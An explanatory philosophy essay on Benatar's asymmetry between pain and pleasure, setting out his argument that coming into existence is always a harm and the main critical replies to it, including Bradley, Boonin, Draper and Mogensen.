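# Benatar's asymmetry between pain and pleasure, and its use in antinatalism and suffering-focused ethics

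## What does Benatar's asymmetry say, and why does Benatar believe it?

Antinatalism is the view that it is morally wrong to bring people, or sentient beings in general, into existence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* separates misanthropic arguments, which start from the harm new people will do to other humans, animals and the environment, from philanthropic arguments, which start from the harm to the new people themselves. The South African philosopher David Benatar has offered both kinds, but he is best known for a philanthropic one. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence always harms the one who comes into existence, however well the life goes. He thinks this is true of every sentient creature, but he writes mostly about humans, partly because readers find the conclusion hardest to accept in their case.

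The argument leans on a much more popular idea. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will live in agony and die young. Nearly everyone agrees that they have a strong reason not to conceive. Now suppose another couple know that their child would be happy. Few people think this couple would wrong the child by staying childless. The philosopher Jan Narveson discussed this difference in 1967, and in 1981 Jeff McMahan named it "the Asymmetry". It now usually goes by the name of the procreation asymmetry: we have strong reason not to create miserable people, but little or no reason to create happy ones. Narveson's defence was that a miserable child has a justified complaint, while a happy child whom nobody creates isn't around to complain. (Timothy Sprigge answered that a happy child would, by the same logic, have a reason to be grateful.)

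A person can accept all of this and still have children, because the procreation asymmetry counts against creating miserable lives, and most parents don't expect their children's lives to be miserable. Benatar's own asymmetry also counts against creating lives that aren't miserable.

### Four claims and a table

Benatar first published the argument in a 1997 paper, which later appeared in Italian as *Perché è meglio non venire mai al mondo* (2022). He makes four claims:

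1. Pain is bad when it is present.
2. Pleasure is good when it is present.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody is there to enjoy it.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless it deprives somebody.

In a later reply to critics, Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), calls this set of claims the basic asymmetry. Pain and pleasure stand for harms and benefits in general, so the argument doesn't depend on thinking that pleasure is all that matters in life. He then compares two scenarios for some possible person:

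| | Scenario A: the person exists | Scenario B: the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

The table omits the "unless" in claim 4 because Scenario B contains nobody to deprive. The "unless" matters a lot in Scenario A, where missing out on a pleasure is bad because it leaves someone in a neutral state when she could have been enjoying herself. Benatar insists that absent pleasures in Scenario B are not neutral states of a person, because no person exists there.

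He also considers two ways of making the table symmetrical. One is to call the absent pleasure in B "bad", but then we ought to regret, for the sake of each possible person, that they never existed, and we don't. The other is to call the absent pain in B neither good nor bad. Benatar finds this too weak, since avoiding the pains of existence seems to him better than neutral.

### What "good" and "not bad" mean in Scenario B

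Many readers struggle with claim 3 because they don't see how the absence of pain can be good if there is nobody for whom it is good.

Benatar answers that the words in the Scenario B column are comparisons with Scenario A. "Good" means better than the pain in A, and "not bad" means not worse than the pleasure in A, both judged by the interests of the person who exists in A. For example, Benatar thinks that if a man suffers from chronic pain, the absence of that pain would have been good judged by his interests, even if the only way to achieve it was for him never to exist. If a couple decide against having a child, we can't say who the child would have been, but we can still judge the absent pain by the interests that child would have had.

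Benatar's argument depends on "not bad" in claim 4 meaning "not worse". In ordinary English, something can be "not bad" and still be much worse than something good. A quiet evening at home isn't bad, for example, but a party might be better. Benatar's use of the phrase rules this out. If the absence of pleasure in B is not worse than the pleasure in A, then the pleasure in A is not better than its absence in B. A reader who accepts claim 4 in the everyday sense therefore hasn't yet granted what the argument requires.

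The comparison also concerns only one individual. It is about personal value, which is how good something is for a particular individual, rather than impersonal value, which is how good it makes the world. Kaila Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, quotes Benatar as saying "I am not making an impersonal evaluation". Benatar neither affirms nor denies that the world is better for having a happy person in it. Draper thinks there are impersonal reasons in favour of happy lives, and this view is compatible with everything in the table.

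Benatar discusses an old Jewish joke: life is so awful that it would be best never to be born, but not one person in a hundred thousand is that lucky. Sigmund Freud called the joke nonsensical, because someone who was never born is not there to be lucky. Benatar agrees that the word "never-existent" refers to nobody, and that never existing is not literally good for anyone. He uses "better never to have been" loosely, to mean that existence is bad for those who do exist.

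Some philosophers object that harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that someone who never existed would not have been in any condition. On this view, coming into existence cannot harm anyone, even a child whose whole life is agony. Benatar offers two replies. The first is that an event may harm someone simply by being bad for that person, provided the alternative would not have been bad. The second draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who discussed people who say they would be better off dead. They needn't believe that death will put them in a better condition, and may just prefer not to go on. In the same way, a life can be so bad that never starting it is preferable.

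### The argument applied to the Lucky Child

The case that tests all this best comes from a critic. David Boonin (2012), in *Better to Be*, imagines a couple who could conceive a Lucky Child, whose life would hold 1,000,000 units of pleasure and only 100 units of pain. Most people would say that this child does extremely well out of being born. Benatar's reasoning goes as follows:

1. In Scenario A the child suffers 100 units of pain. In Scenario B there is no pain, and its absence is good, meaning better than the pain in A. So B has an advantage.
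2. In Scenario A the child enjoys 1,000,000 units of pleasure. In Scenario B there is no pleasure, but its absence is not bad, meaning not worse than the pleasure in A. So A has no advantage here.
3. Nothing else favours A. (Draper makes this assumption explicit.)
4. B is therefore better than A in one respect and worse in none. B is better, and coming into existence harms the Lucky Child.

The size of the pleasure never enters the calculation. Give the child a billion units, or a trillion, and the result is the same.

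An obvious objection is that 1,000,000 minus 100 leaves an enormous surplus. Benatar replies that this subtraction compares the wrong things, because both numbers come from Scenario A. The surplus measures how well the child's life goes if the child exists. To conclude from it that A is better than B, we have to score everything in B at zero, and scoring the absent pain at zero means giving up claim 3.

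Benatar accepts that the harm to the Lucky Child would be small. He holds that even a life of utter bliss marred by a single pin-prick is worse for the person living it than never existing, but only by a minuscule amount. If all lives were like that, he says, the benefits to other people, including parents, would easily outweigh the harm of creating those lives. So the asymmetry doesn't show by itself that having children is wrong. C. J. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, quotes Benatar conceding that the asymmetry argument alone is "insufficient to yield the anti-natalist conclusion". To reach that conclusion, he also relies on a separate argument that human lives are much worse than people think.

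Benatar also wrote in the 1997 paper that the more the good in a life exceeds the bad, the smaller the disadvantage of having come into existence. Pleasure can reduce the disadvantage even though it is no advantage over never existing, presumably because an existing person who lacks pleasure is deprived, which is one more bad thing about that life.

Without the pin-prick of pain in Scenario A, Scenario B would lose its only advantage, and A would still have none. Benatar says that such a life would be neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. When he says that coming into existence is "always" a harm, he means that it is a harm in every actual case, because every actual life contains some pain, and not that it is necessarily a harm. The result is still startling, because a life with a million units of pleasure and no pain would be no better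 than never existing.

### The four judgments behind the claims

Benatar says the basic asymmetry strikes him as a fundamental moral truth, and he suspects that most people accept it until they see what it implies. His main argument for it is that it best explains four judgments people already make. Three appeared in the 1997 paper, and the book added the fourth.

The judgment about procreational duties, also called the procreation asymmetry, is that we have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives but no duty to create people who would lead happy ones. Benatar explains this by saying that the misery would be bad and its absence good, whereas the happiness would be good but its absence not bad. One rival explanation is that we have no duty to create happy people because parenthood demands sacrifices. Benatar thinks this is wrong because it implies that we do have such a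 duty whenever creating them requires little sacrifice.

Most parents share this judgment, yet it can be used as evidence for a view that hardly any of them hold, because the theory meant to explain it goes further. The procreation asymmetry is about whole lives, miserable or happy, and gives no reason against creating the Lucky Child, whose life is very happy. But the basic asymmetry applies to the pains and pleasures within a life, so the child's 100 units of pain still count against creating him.

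Another judgment is that it sounds strange to say one is having a baby for the baby's own sake, but not strange for a couple who carry a terrible hereditary disease to say they are staying childless for the sake of the child they would have had. Benatar argues that if absent pleasures were bad even when they deprived no one, having a child for the child's own sake wouldn't seem odd, and many people would have a stronger moral reason to have more children.

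Regret follows the same pattern. Parents whose child leads a wretched life can regret, for the child's sake, having had the child. People who never had children may grieve over it, but they grieve for themselves and the experiences they missed. Benatar thinks we can't regret a lost good for the sake of somebody who never exists. He denies that this is because we don't know who the child would have been, since we can regret, for the sake of an unknown but existing person, that a benefit never reached him.

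The judgment he added in the book concerns faraway places. We are sad for people suffering in a distant country, but when we hear that an island is uninhabited, we are not sad for the happy people who might have lived there. Similarly, nobody mourns the absence of Martians, but if Martians existed and were suffering, we would regret it for their sake. An obvious objection is that nobody rejoices over the absence of pain on Mars, either. Benatar replies that we shouldn't expect joy, because its opposite is melancholy, and distant suffering doesn't usually make us melancholy. The opposite of "regrettable" is "welcome", and he thinks that if asked whether the absence of suffering was a good feature of never existing, we would have to say yes.

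Benatar therefore supports the basic asymmetry by inference to the best explanation. He starts from judgments that people already accept and adopts the principle that best explains them. Fumitake Yoshizawa (2022), in *Reconstructing David Benatar’s Asymmetry Argument*, says that this explanatory power is the only positive support Benatar presents, and that the other parts of his case serve to show that the view is consistent.

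Benatar admits that not everyone shares the judgments his argument depends on. Utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure as well as minimise pain will tend to regret absent pleasure even when nobody is deprived of it. Benatar thinks they are mistaken because happiness is valuable for being good for people, and people are not valuable as containers for happiness. In his view, we should make people happy but need not create more people who would be happy. He adds in the 2012 reply that almost all the philosophers who have written about future people accept the judgment about procreational duties. He also grants that wide agreement doesn't make a view true.

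Critics may instead accept the judgments and look for a better explanation. Draper reports that Benatar challenges them to explain all four, not just some, and says that even if they explain them piece by piece, his own account has the advantage of being unified. The demand is fair, but the four judgments overlap a good deal, so they give his account less support than four independent judgments would. For example, anyone who finds it odd to have a child for the child's own sake will probably also find it odd to regret, for the child's sake, not having had one.

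### What Benatar does not claim

Benatar thinks the phrase "a life worth living" covers two different standards. A life is worth starting if beginning it would be good, or at least no harm. A life is worth continuing if an existing person has good reason to go on with it, which is a lower standard. He gives the example of a missing limb. Most people think that life without a limb is well worth continuing, and many of them also think it better not to create someone who will lack one. Benatar rejects pro-mortalism, the view that death is usually or always better for a person than continued life, although people often take him to be saying that we would all be better off dead.

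Derek Parfit challenged this distinction. He argued that if doctors benefit someone by saving their life just after it has started, even though this leaves them with a severe but not catastrophic impairment, then plausibly starting their life with the same impairment benefits them too. Benatar replies that there is no moment "just after" a life starts, at least in the sense that matters morally. A merely possible person has no interest in staying alive, and an existing person develops one gradually. Once that interest is strong, it can outweigh a great deal.

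The table of Scenarios A and B therefore can't be used to decide whether anyone should go on living, because it lacks a third scenario in which the person exists and then stops existing. Benatar wrote in 1997 that death happens to the person who dies, whereas never existing happens to nobody. He regards death as a serious harm, and he counts the fact that everyone who is born must die as another thing wrong with being born. Leak, who thinks Benatar's view leads to pro-mortalism anyway, says Benatar considers death bad both because it deprives us of future goods and because it annihilates us.

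Benatar thinks people have a moral duty not to procreate, but he doesn't want the law to stop them from having children. He treats procreative freedom as a legal right, so people can be legally free to do what he considers wrong. In a 2019 exchange with the philosopher Christine Overall, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that "contraception and abortion should not be legally mandatory", even though he believes morality requires contraception and early abortion.

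## Are the four claims true, and are they consistent?

Claims 2 and 4 are the hardest to reconcile. If the Lucky Child's pleasure is good, and its absence in Scenario B is not good, then the pleasure seems better than its absence. Benatar has to deny this, because "not bad" in claim 4 means "not worse". *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* (Bradley 2010) argues that Benatar can't deny it without contradicting himself.

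### Two definitions of "good"

Philosophers have two main ways of defining "good" in terms of "better", and Bradley runs his argument with each. Albert Brogan and G. H. von Wright held that something is good if it is better than its own absence. The argument is then very short:

1. The Lucky Child's pleasure in Scenario A is good (claim 2).
2. So it is better than its absence.
3. But claim 4, in the sense Benatar needs, implies that it is not better than its absence in Scenario B.

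Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa held instead that something is good if it is better than something indifferent. From this they derived a theorem: whatever is good is better than whatever is not good. The argument now goes:

1. The pleasure in Scenario A is good (claim 2).
2. Its absence in Scenario B is not good. Benatar accepts this, since he calls it only "not bad".
3. So the pleasure is better than its absence, and claim 4 is false.

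Bradley states this in terms of value in general, whereas Benatar is talking about value for a person. The difference doesn't help Benatar much, because "good for her" and "better for her" seem to be connected in the same way as "good" and "better".

Benatar replied to Bradley and seven other critics in *Still Better Never to Have Been* (2012). According to Draper, his reply is that "the absence of pleasure" covers two situations, one in which someone exists and goes without the pleasure and one in which no one exists. When we call pleasure good, we can mean that it is better than the first situation, which is a deprivation, whereas claim 4 is about the second.

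This deals with the first definition, but only because Benatar treats pain differently. He counts pain as worse than its absence, both when a person exists without pain and when nobody exists. If he restricted "the absence of pain" as he restricts "the absence of pleasure", pain would be bad only in comparison with a person's being free of it, and claim 3 would have no support. So he avoids the contradiction, but he still has to show that pain and pleasure differ in this way.

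The second definition poses a harder problem for Benatar because it compares pleasure with anything indifferent, and the absent pleasure in B looks indifferent. Bradley considers two replies. The first is that absent pleasure in B has no value at all, not even zero. Benatar seems to invite this reply when he insists that absent pleasures in B are not neutral states of a person. But absent pains in B aren't states of a person either, so they too would have no value and couldn't be better than anything. Benatar also rules out this reply by describing both absences in Scenario B as intrinsically neutral.

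The other escape is to say that pleasure and its absence in B are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Bradley objects that there is no reason, apart from rescuing the argument, to think that never existing can be compared with pain but not with pleasure. He also argues that if the two absences can be compared with each other, and pains with pleasures, then pleasure must be comparable with its absence.

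That last step doesn't follow, because two things can both be better than a third and still be incomparable with each other. Pleasure and never existing could both be better than pain without either being better than the other. Draper gives this response, arguing that no single set of standards ranks pleasure against its absence when nobody exists. The four claims can therefore be made consistent. But Benatar doesn't discuss incomparability, as Bradley points out, and it isn't obvious that his conclusion still follows if pleasure and never existing are incomparable.

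### Sick and Healthy

Benatar uses an analogy to show that something can be good for one person without being an advantage over another. Sick often falls ill, but he has the capacity to recover quickly. Healthy lacks that capacity, but he never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, yet it doesn't make him better off than Healthy in any respect, because Healthy has no use for it. Benatar thinks that pleasure, similarly, is good for people who exist but gives them no advantage over never existing.

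The philosopher Skott Brill objects that a fast recovery is only an instrumental good. It is worth having because it shortens illness, so someone who never gets ill loses nothing by lacking it. Pleasure is an intrinsic good, worth having for itself. Brill holds that the absence of an intrinsic good is always worse than its presence, even if the absence is neutral in itself.

Benatar replies that he had already established the asymmetry and that the analogy only illustrates it. This somewhat understates the analogy's role, since in the book he called it the best way to see what is wrong with scoring the absent pleasure in Scenario B at zero.

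In his other, more interesting reply, Benatar says that "pleasure is intrinsically good" could mean that it is good for beings who exist to have pleasure, or that it is good that there be beings who have it. Brill's objection depends on the second meaning. Benatar asks us to imagine "shmersons", creatures who don't exist but would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. He thinks it would be bizarre to say that the world is worse for lacking their pleasure, and concludes that the pleasure would be good for shmersons, but only if they existed.

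The distinction is real, and it shows that Benatar can call pleasure intrinsically good without contradicting claim 4, but not that claim 4 is true. Someone could agree that we have no reason to regret the missing shmersons and still think that a shmerson who existed and had a wonderful life would be better off for having existed.

The analogy has another problem, which this reply doesn't address. A quick recovery can at best undo the harm of being ill, so it could never make Sick better off than Healthy. The Lucky Child's 1,000,000 units of pleasure appear to do far more than make up for 100 units of pain, so quick recovery is a poor model for pleasure.

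### Better without being good

By granting that both absences are intrinsically neutral, Benatar locates the asymmetry entirely in how we compare the scenarios. Lohmar, in *The Problem with Evaluating the Comparative Prudential Value of Procreation Asymmetrically*, argues that this is where it goes wrong. ("Prudential value" is another term for personal value.)

We normally work out how much better one thing is than another by subtraction. Benatar's treatment of pain fits this pattern. The Lucky Child's pain scores minus 100 and its absence scores zero, so its absence is better by 100. By the same method, the presence of his pleasure would be better than its absence by 1,000,000. Benatar has to forbid this subtraction for pleasure when one of the scenarios contains nobody, while allowing it when we compare two lives that the same child might lead. Lohmar concludes that, on Benatar's view,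 how good two outcomes are for someone doesn't determine which is better for them. Never existing is supposed to be better for the Lucky Child, even though it isn't good for him and his life is very good for him.

Lohmar argues that facts about people's interests don't explain the difference. Benatar says we should judge Scenario B by the interests of the person who exists in Scenario A. Lohmar, like earlier critics, replies that this person has an interest in pleasure as well as in avoiding pain, so if a headache counts in favour of never existing, a wonderful concert counts against it. Lohmar finds the same symmetry when he counts only the interests of actual people. Someone with a miserable life can say that never existing would have been better for her, and someone with a happy life can say that it would have been worse.

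Lohmar says that Benatar's asymmetry calls for an explanation. Benatar might answer that it is basic, and that explanations have to stop somewhere. But when Jeff McMahan suggested that the procreation asymmetry might be basic, Benatar replied that it "invites an explanation". It is hard to see why Lohmar's demand would be less fair than Benatar's.

Another problem arises when we compare more than two outcomes. Brown (2013), in *Reply to Benatar*, imagines that Jemima might never exist, might live with some pleasure and no pain, or might live with more pleasure and no pain. Benatar says we should be indifferent between never existing and a life that contains only good. On his view, both of Jemima's possible lives are therefore as good as never existing, although one is clearly better than the other.

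Treating the painless lives as incomparable with never existing would solve this, but not a variant in Lohmar's paper, adapted here to the Lucky Child. By Benatar's argument, never existing is better for the child than his actual life. That life, with its million units of pleasure, is far better for him than a painless life with a single unit. Since "better than" is transitive, never existing should also be better for him than the painless life. But Benatar says that a life containing only good is not a harm.

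Benatar may be able to avoid this problem. Brown reports that he considers never existing better than a life with neither pleasure nor pain, presumably because a person living such a life is deprived. He could say that a child with only one unit of pleasure is deprived too, so the child's life isn't purely good. But he would then have to say how much pleasure is enough to avoid deprivation. If a person with a thousand units is deprived of the next thousand, no painless life is purely good, and Benatar must give up his view that such a life would be harmless. His other option is to accept that "better than" is not always transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Philosophers such as Larry Temkin have defended that idea in other debates, but accepting it would be a major concession.

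Lohmar adds a case in which Ada exists, having a daughter would add 3 units to Ada's well-being, and the daughter's life would contain 1 unit of pain. The daughter's own pleasures don't count in favour of creating her, but Ada's do, so the birth is good on balance by 2 units. Benatar can't easily reject this conclusion, because he allows that benefits to others could outweigh the harm of creating a life with very little pain in it. Once the daughter exists, her pleasures count too, so the same calculation favours her having a child, and so on for each generation. Each of a million births would be an improvement when judged in turn. Judged from the beginning, though, the million births would bring only 3 units of benefit that count, all of them Ada's, and 1,000,000 units of harm. A defender could say that Ada should foresee the whole chain and not start it. But she would then be preventing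 births that the theory would later count as good one by one.

These points make the four claims harder to accept, though they don't prove that the claims contradict each other. The case for the claims therefore depends heavily on whether they are the best explanation of the four judgments.

### Other explanations of the four judgments

One response is to deny the judgments. David Spurrett observes that people do say they want a child for the child's sake. Benatar answers that people also address the dead in eulogies, and that doing so is still strange. Most critics accept at least some of the judgments and try to explain them differently.

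Boonin offers the most developed alternative, which combines two principles. The Relational Symmetry Principle treats pain and pleasure alike. The absence of a pain is better than its presence if its absence better serves the interests of an actual person, or of a possible person who would have to exist to feel the pain. The absence of a pleasure is worse than its presence under the matching conditions. Under the Actual Persons Principle, it is wrong, other things being equal, to choose an option that results in there being an actual person for whom you made things worse.

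If the couple conceive the Lucky Child, he becomes an actual person, but existence serves his interests well, so they haven't made things worse for him. If they don't conceive him, the outcome is worse by the interests he would have had, but there is no actual person for whom it is worse. Both choices are therefore permissible. If the numbers were swapped, so that the child would have 100 units of pleasure and 1,000,000 of pain, conceiving him would be wrong because it would create an actual person for whom things are worse. Boonin thus gets the procreation asymmetry without concluding that the Lucky Child is harmed.

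Benatar's first charge is that Boonin's argument begs the question. To apply the symmetry principle, we must already know whether existing would better serve a possible child's interests. Boonin assumes that it would for the Lucky Child, but Benatar can assume that it never does for any child, and nothing in the principle proves him wrong. The charge is correct, but it matters less than Benatar suggests, because Boonin doesn't have to refute him from premises they both accept. If a principle that most people find natural explains the judgments equally well, the judgments no longer favour Benatar's principle.

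The second charge is more damaging. The Actual Persons Principle is about what we may do, so it can explain only the judgment about duties. The other three judgments are about what is good or bad for people, and the symmetry principle conflicts with them. It implies that the Lucky Child's non-existence would be worse than his existence, judged by his interests. It would then make sense to have him for his own sake, to regret not having had him, and to feel sorry about the happy people missing from an empty island. Boonin could avoid the conflict by rejecting the other three judgments, but then he would no longer be explaining them.

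Benatar also asks why we should accept the Actual Persons Principle and not its mirror image, on which it is wrong to pass up a chance to create someone for whom things would be better. He suspects that any answer will give priority to avoiding harm over providing benefits, at least when we create people. That might let Boonin avoid the asymmetry, but Benatar thinks any actual child would suffer so much harm that this priority would itself rule out having children.

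Elizabeth Harman proposes that we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. This explains why creating a miserable child is worse than failing to create a happy one. Draper replies that it isn't obvious we have even a weak reason to create happy people. Draper also points out that Harman's proposal doesn't explain why we have a much stronger reason to give an existing person decades of extra happiness than to create a new person who would enjoy decades of happiness. Claim 4 explains this, because only the existing person would be deprived if we did neither. Harman could add a principle that favours people who already exist, but her account would then need two principles where Benatar's needs one.

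Two other proposals are simpler. Thaddeus Metz suggests that it is permissible to start a life if and only if the life would be worth continuing. Benatar replies, with some justification, that this restates the judgment about duties without explaining it. Rivka Weinberg argues that only those who exist at some time have interests, so we owe nothing to people who never will. Benatar answers that she applies this selectively, because she considers the miserable child who would exist if we did the wrong thing but not the happy child who would exist if we created one.

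So far Benatar comes out fairly well. His rivals tend to explain the judgment about duties and struggle with the other three.

### Whole lives and parts of lives

*A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument* (Yoshizawa 2021) raises a problem that doesn't depend on any rival principle. The four judgments are about whole lives, but Benatar applies his claims to the pains and pleasures within a life. Yoshizawa asks what happens if we change the order.

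If we apply the claims to each pain and pleasure before judging the whole life, as Benatar does, every life with any pain in it counts as a harm, which doesn't match what people think. They don't believe that a child's happy life is a reason against having the child, and they aren't pleased to hear that no happy people live on some island.

Now suppose we judge the life as a whole first, and then apply Benatar's claims to lives. A miserable life is bad and its absence good, while a happy life is good and its absence not bad. This explains all four judgments with the same asymmetry Benatar uses. But it no longer follows that the Lucky Child is harmed. His life is clearly happy, and we already counted his 100 units of pain when we judged it so. Benatar's conclusion follows only if we apply the asymmetry to pains and pleasures directly, and that version doesn't fit the judgments.

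Benatar could point out that his version doesn't strictly contradict the judgments. If all procreation is a harm, it is still true that we have no duty to create happy people. He also suggested, in reply to Yoshizawa, that the judgments reflect the loose way people ordinarily think, so a more exact theory may go beyond them. Yoshizawa accepts that a good explanation can do this, but not when another explains the judgments at least as well.

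The philosopher Tim Bayne had earlier proposed explaining the judgments by an asymmetry between good and bad lives. Benatar objected that this merely repeats what needs explaining, and that his own explanation is more fundamental. Yoshizawa thinks the first objection is uncharitable, since a claim about which lives are good or bad can explain a claim about our duties. The second objection is stronger, because a life is made up of its parts, and one might expect a fundamental truth about harm to apply to them. But Benatar says his claims hold for harms and benefits of every kind, and he has given no independent reason to think they apply more fundamentally to a pinprick than to a life.

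This objection damages Benatar's positive case most, because it implies that the Lucky Child is unharmed even if his judgments and the form of his asymmetry are correct. Yoshizawa returned to the subject in *The Wrong Inference to the Best Explanation for Anti-Natalism* (2025). *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry* holds that the argument is basically correct but criticises Benatar's attempt to support it by inference to the best explanation.

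## If the four claims are true, is it always better never to be born?

Suppose Benatar's four claims are true. Scenario B, in which the Lucky Child never exists, is then better than Scenario A in one respect, because it lacks the 100 units of pain, and worse in none. Benatar concludes that B is better overall. His rule seems safe. For example, if two flats have the same rent and the same rooms, but one is quieter, the quieter one is better.

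The rule works for the flats because everything else about them is equal. According to claim 4, however, the missing pleasure in B is only "not worse" than the pleasure in A, so the two might be equally good or they might be incomparable. Several critics argue that if they are incomparable, Benatar's conclusion doesn't follow.

### Pleasure that counts only if someone exists

Draper accepts the four claims and derives them from a principle called the Fundamental Asymmetry. It holds that a possible person's pain has unconditional disvalue, meaning it counts against an outcome whether or not that person ever exists. The person's pleasure has conditional value, meaning it counts only if the person exists at some time. Avoiding the pain is therefore good even if nobody comes into existence (claim 3), while missing the pleasure is bad only for someone who exists (claim 4).

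It follows that the standards for judging the Lucky Child's life depend on whether he exists:

| | Value of his life | Value of never existing | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that hold if he exists | 1,000,000 − 100 = +999,900 | 0 | His life |
| Standards that hold if he never exists | 0 − 100 = −100 | 0 | Never existing |

Draper considers two ways of reaching an overall verdict. One is to use only the standards that the two rows share. The Lucky Child's pain is bad by the standards of both rows, but his pleasure is good by the standards of only one, so never existing is better, as Benatar says. The other way, which Draper prefers, is to treat the two sets of standards as equals. If they agree, we accept the result, and if they disagree, the outcomes are incomparable. On this approach, neither the Lucky Child's life nor never existing is better for him than the other.

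If the numbers are swapped, so that the child has 100 units of pleasure and 1,000,000 of pain, his life scores −999,900 by one set of standards and −1,000,000 by the other. Never existing is better by both sets, so the theory still implies that it is wrong to create miserable people. It also explains why having a child for the child's own sake sounds odd, since on this theory a happy life is never better for the child than not existing. The theory explains all four of Benatar's judgments, because it implies the claims he uses to explain them.

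On this view, the Lucky Child's pleasure gives his parents no reason to create him, but it cancels the reason his pain would otherwise give them not to. Similarly, if a friend tells you the bridge is closed, you have a reason to take another route. If you then learn that she meant a different bridge, that reason disappears, but you haven't gained a reason to cross this one.

Draper's main argument for treating the standards as equals is that it fits common sense, which holds that never existing would not have been better for someone whose life contains far more good than bad. Benatar rejects this judgment, so he could object that Draper assumes what is in dispute. But Benatar's own case rests on judgments that most people share, and it would be odd for him to give no weight to this one, which many people hold more firmly than those.

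To defend his conclusion, Benatar would have to show either that we should use only the shared standards, or that the Fundamental Asymmetry is false even though his four claims are true. He could argue that a reason that holds whatever the parents do is more secure than one that depends on their creating the child. This argument has some appeal, but he would still need to explain why a million units of pleasure shouldn't affect the verdict at all.

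Draper's theory has problems too. Draper admits that the Fundamental Asymmetry is very puzzling. The theory is also rather coarse, since it gives the same verdict for a child with 101 units of pleasure and 100 of pain as for the Lucky Child.

### Can a bad thing and a neutral thing add up to something that isn't bad?

Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, attacks the same step without relying on conditional value. He says Benatar assumes what the philosopher Johann Frick calls the Decomposition Principle: if one part of a change is bad and the rest is neutral, the change as a whole is bad. On this principle, creating the Lucky Child is bad overall because his pain counts against creating him and his pleasure doesn't count in favor of it.

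John Broome noticed that this principle can fail if "neutral" means incomparable. He called such neutrality "greedy", because it would be "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them". Broome found this hard to believe and concluded that adding happy people isn't neutral. Mogensen argues that those who think it is neutral should give up the Decomposition Principle.

Southan, in a summary of the paper, gives names to the people in one of its examples. In the first outcome, Poppy exists alone with a well-being of 5. In the second, Diego and Eva exist too, each with a well-being of 1. In the third, Poppy still has 5, but Diego has −1 and Eva has 5. The argument runs:

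1. Poppy's existing alone is not better than the second outcome, because adding people with good lives is neutral.
2. The third outcome is better than the second, because Eva gains more than Diego loses.
3. If Poppy's existing alone were better than the third outcome, it would also be better than the second, which contradicts step 1.
4. So Poppy's existing alone is not better than the third outcome, even though the third adds one bad life and one "neutral" good one.

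Mogensen then applies this reasoning within a single life. Davina could have a mild life, with a well-being of 1 in each of two periods, or a mixed life, with 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. The mixed life seems better for her. Benatar says that a life without suffering, like the mild one, is neither a harm nor a benefit. But if never existing were better than the mixed life, it would also be better than the mild one.

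Lohmar used a case with the same structure to challenge Benatar's claims about value. Mogensen grants those claims but disputes the inference from them to the conclusion. Benatar could give the same replies as before, about deprivation and transitivity, but they would have the same drawbacks.

### Two points of view

Piller (2022) argues in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism* that the conclusion depends on an ambiguity. Kierkegaard wrote that whether you marry or not, you will regret it. A single person may long for company and then, once married, long for freedom. Marrying changes the person's standards, so whether marriage looks better depends on whether we use the standards from before or after it.

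Piller thinks we can likewise judge existence "from here", assuming the person exists, or "from there", assuming the person never does. Pain is bad for the person and pleasure is good when judged from here, but nothing is good or bad for anyone when judged from there. Piller says Benatar judges the pain from here and the pleasure from there, then adds the results together.

If that were allowed, we could also do the reverse. The miserable child has 100 units of pleasure and 1,000,000 of pain. His pleasure is an advantage of existing when judged from the world where he exists. His pain is no disadvantage when judged from the world where he doesn't, because nobody exists there to suffer it. Existence would then have an advantage and no disadvantage, so we would have to say that a life of agony benefits him. Piller concludes that we must stick to one point of view. Judged from the world where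 he exists, the Lucky Child's life is much better for him than never existing, which is a stronger verdict than Draper's.

Benatar can answer that he isn't switching points of view, because pain counts from both. He asserts this in claim 3, and it would block the argument that agony is a benefit. Piller doubts that anything can be good or bad for someone who never exists. He says that a family's house burning down is not bad for a third child they never had. But even if Benatar is right about this, he has only established that pain is unconditionally bad, which Draper already grants.

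### Adding happy people to the world

Benatar's conclusion has large consequences for population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Derek Parfit imagined a world containing only Adam and Eve, living in bliss. He thought it absurd to say that adding billions of people with slightly less blissful lives would make this world worse. Benatar accepts that it would, and Draper quotes him as writing that "it would have indeed been better if no lives had been added".

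Benatar replies that Parfit's phrase "worth living" covers both lives worth starting and lives worth continuing. If the extra lives are only worth continuing, he says, adding them can make things worse. If Parfit means lives worth starting, Benatar agrees that adding them couldn't make things worse, but he says there are no such lives. Draper calls the distinction a distraction, since we can describe the extra lives simply as ones in which the good far exceeds the bad. He also offers a harder case for Benatar, in which the newcomers are happier than Adam and Eve. As long as the newcomers feel any pain, Benatar must say that adding them makes things worse, even though it raises average happiness.

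In return, Benatar can avoid a puzzle posed by Parfit. Parfit starts with ten billion blissful people and adds ten billion whose lives are good but less so. He then gives everyone the same quality of life, just below bliss. If neither step makes things worse, we can repeat them until we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit used the name "the repugnant conclusion" for the claim that this last world is better than the first. Benatar rejects the first addition because he thinks it harms everyone it adds.

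Draper gives a version that is harder for Benatar to answer. Suppose the people in the enormous population have very little pleasure but no pain, while the blissful people have some pain. Benatar's theory then implies that the enormous population is better. He replies that such lives are impossible, because a long life with so little pleasure would involve tedium, which is a kind of suffering, and a short one would be bad because it was short. Neither reply is convincing, since people who never suffer might spend much of their time feeling nothing in particular, and a short life may lack good things without containing anything bad.

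Under Draper's own theory, the blissful and the enormous populations are incomparable in personal value, so Draper has to appeal to impersonal value to say that the blissful world is better.

Parfit's other well-known puzzle is about a 14-year-old girl who has a child now, giving him a poor start in life. If she waited, she would have a different child with a better start. Many people think she should wait, but her actual child's life is worth living, and he wouldn't have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say whom she wrongs. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Benatar can say that she harms her child by creating him, but he must also say that if she waited, she would harm the later, happier child in the same way.

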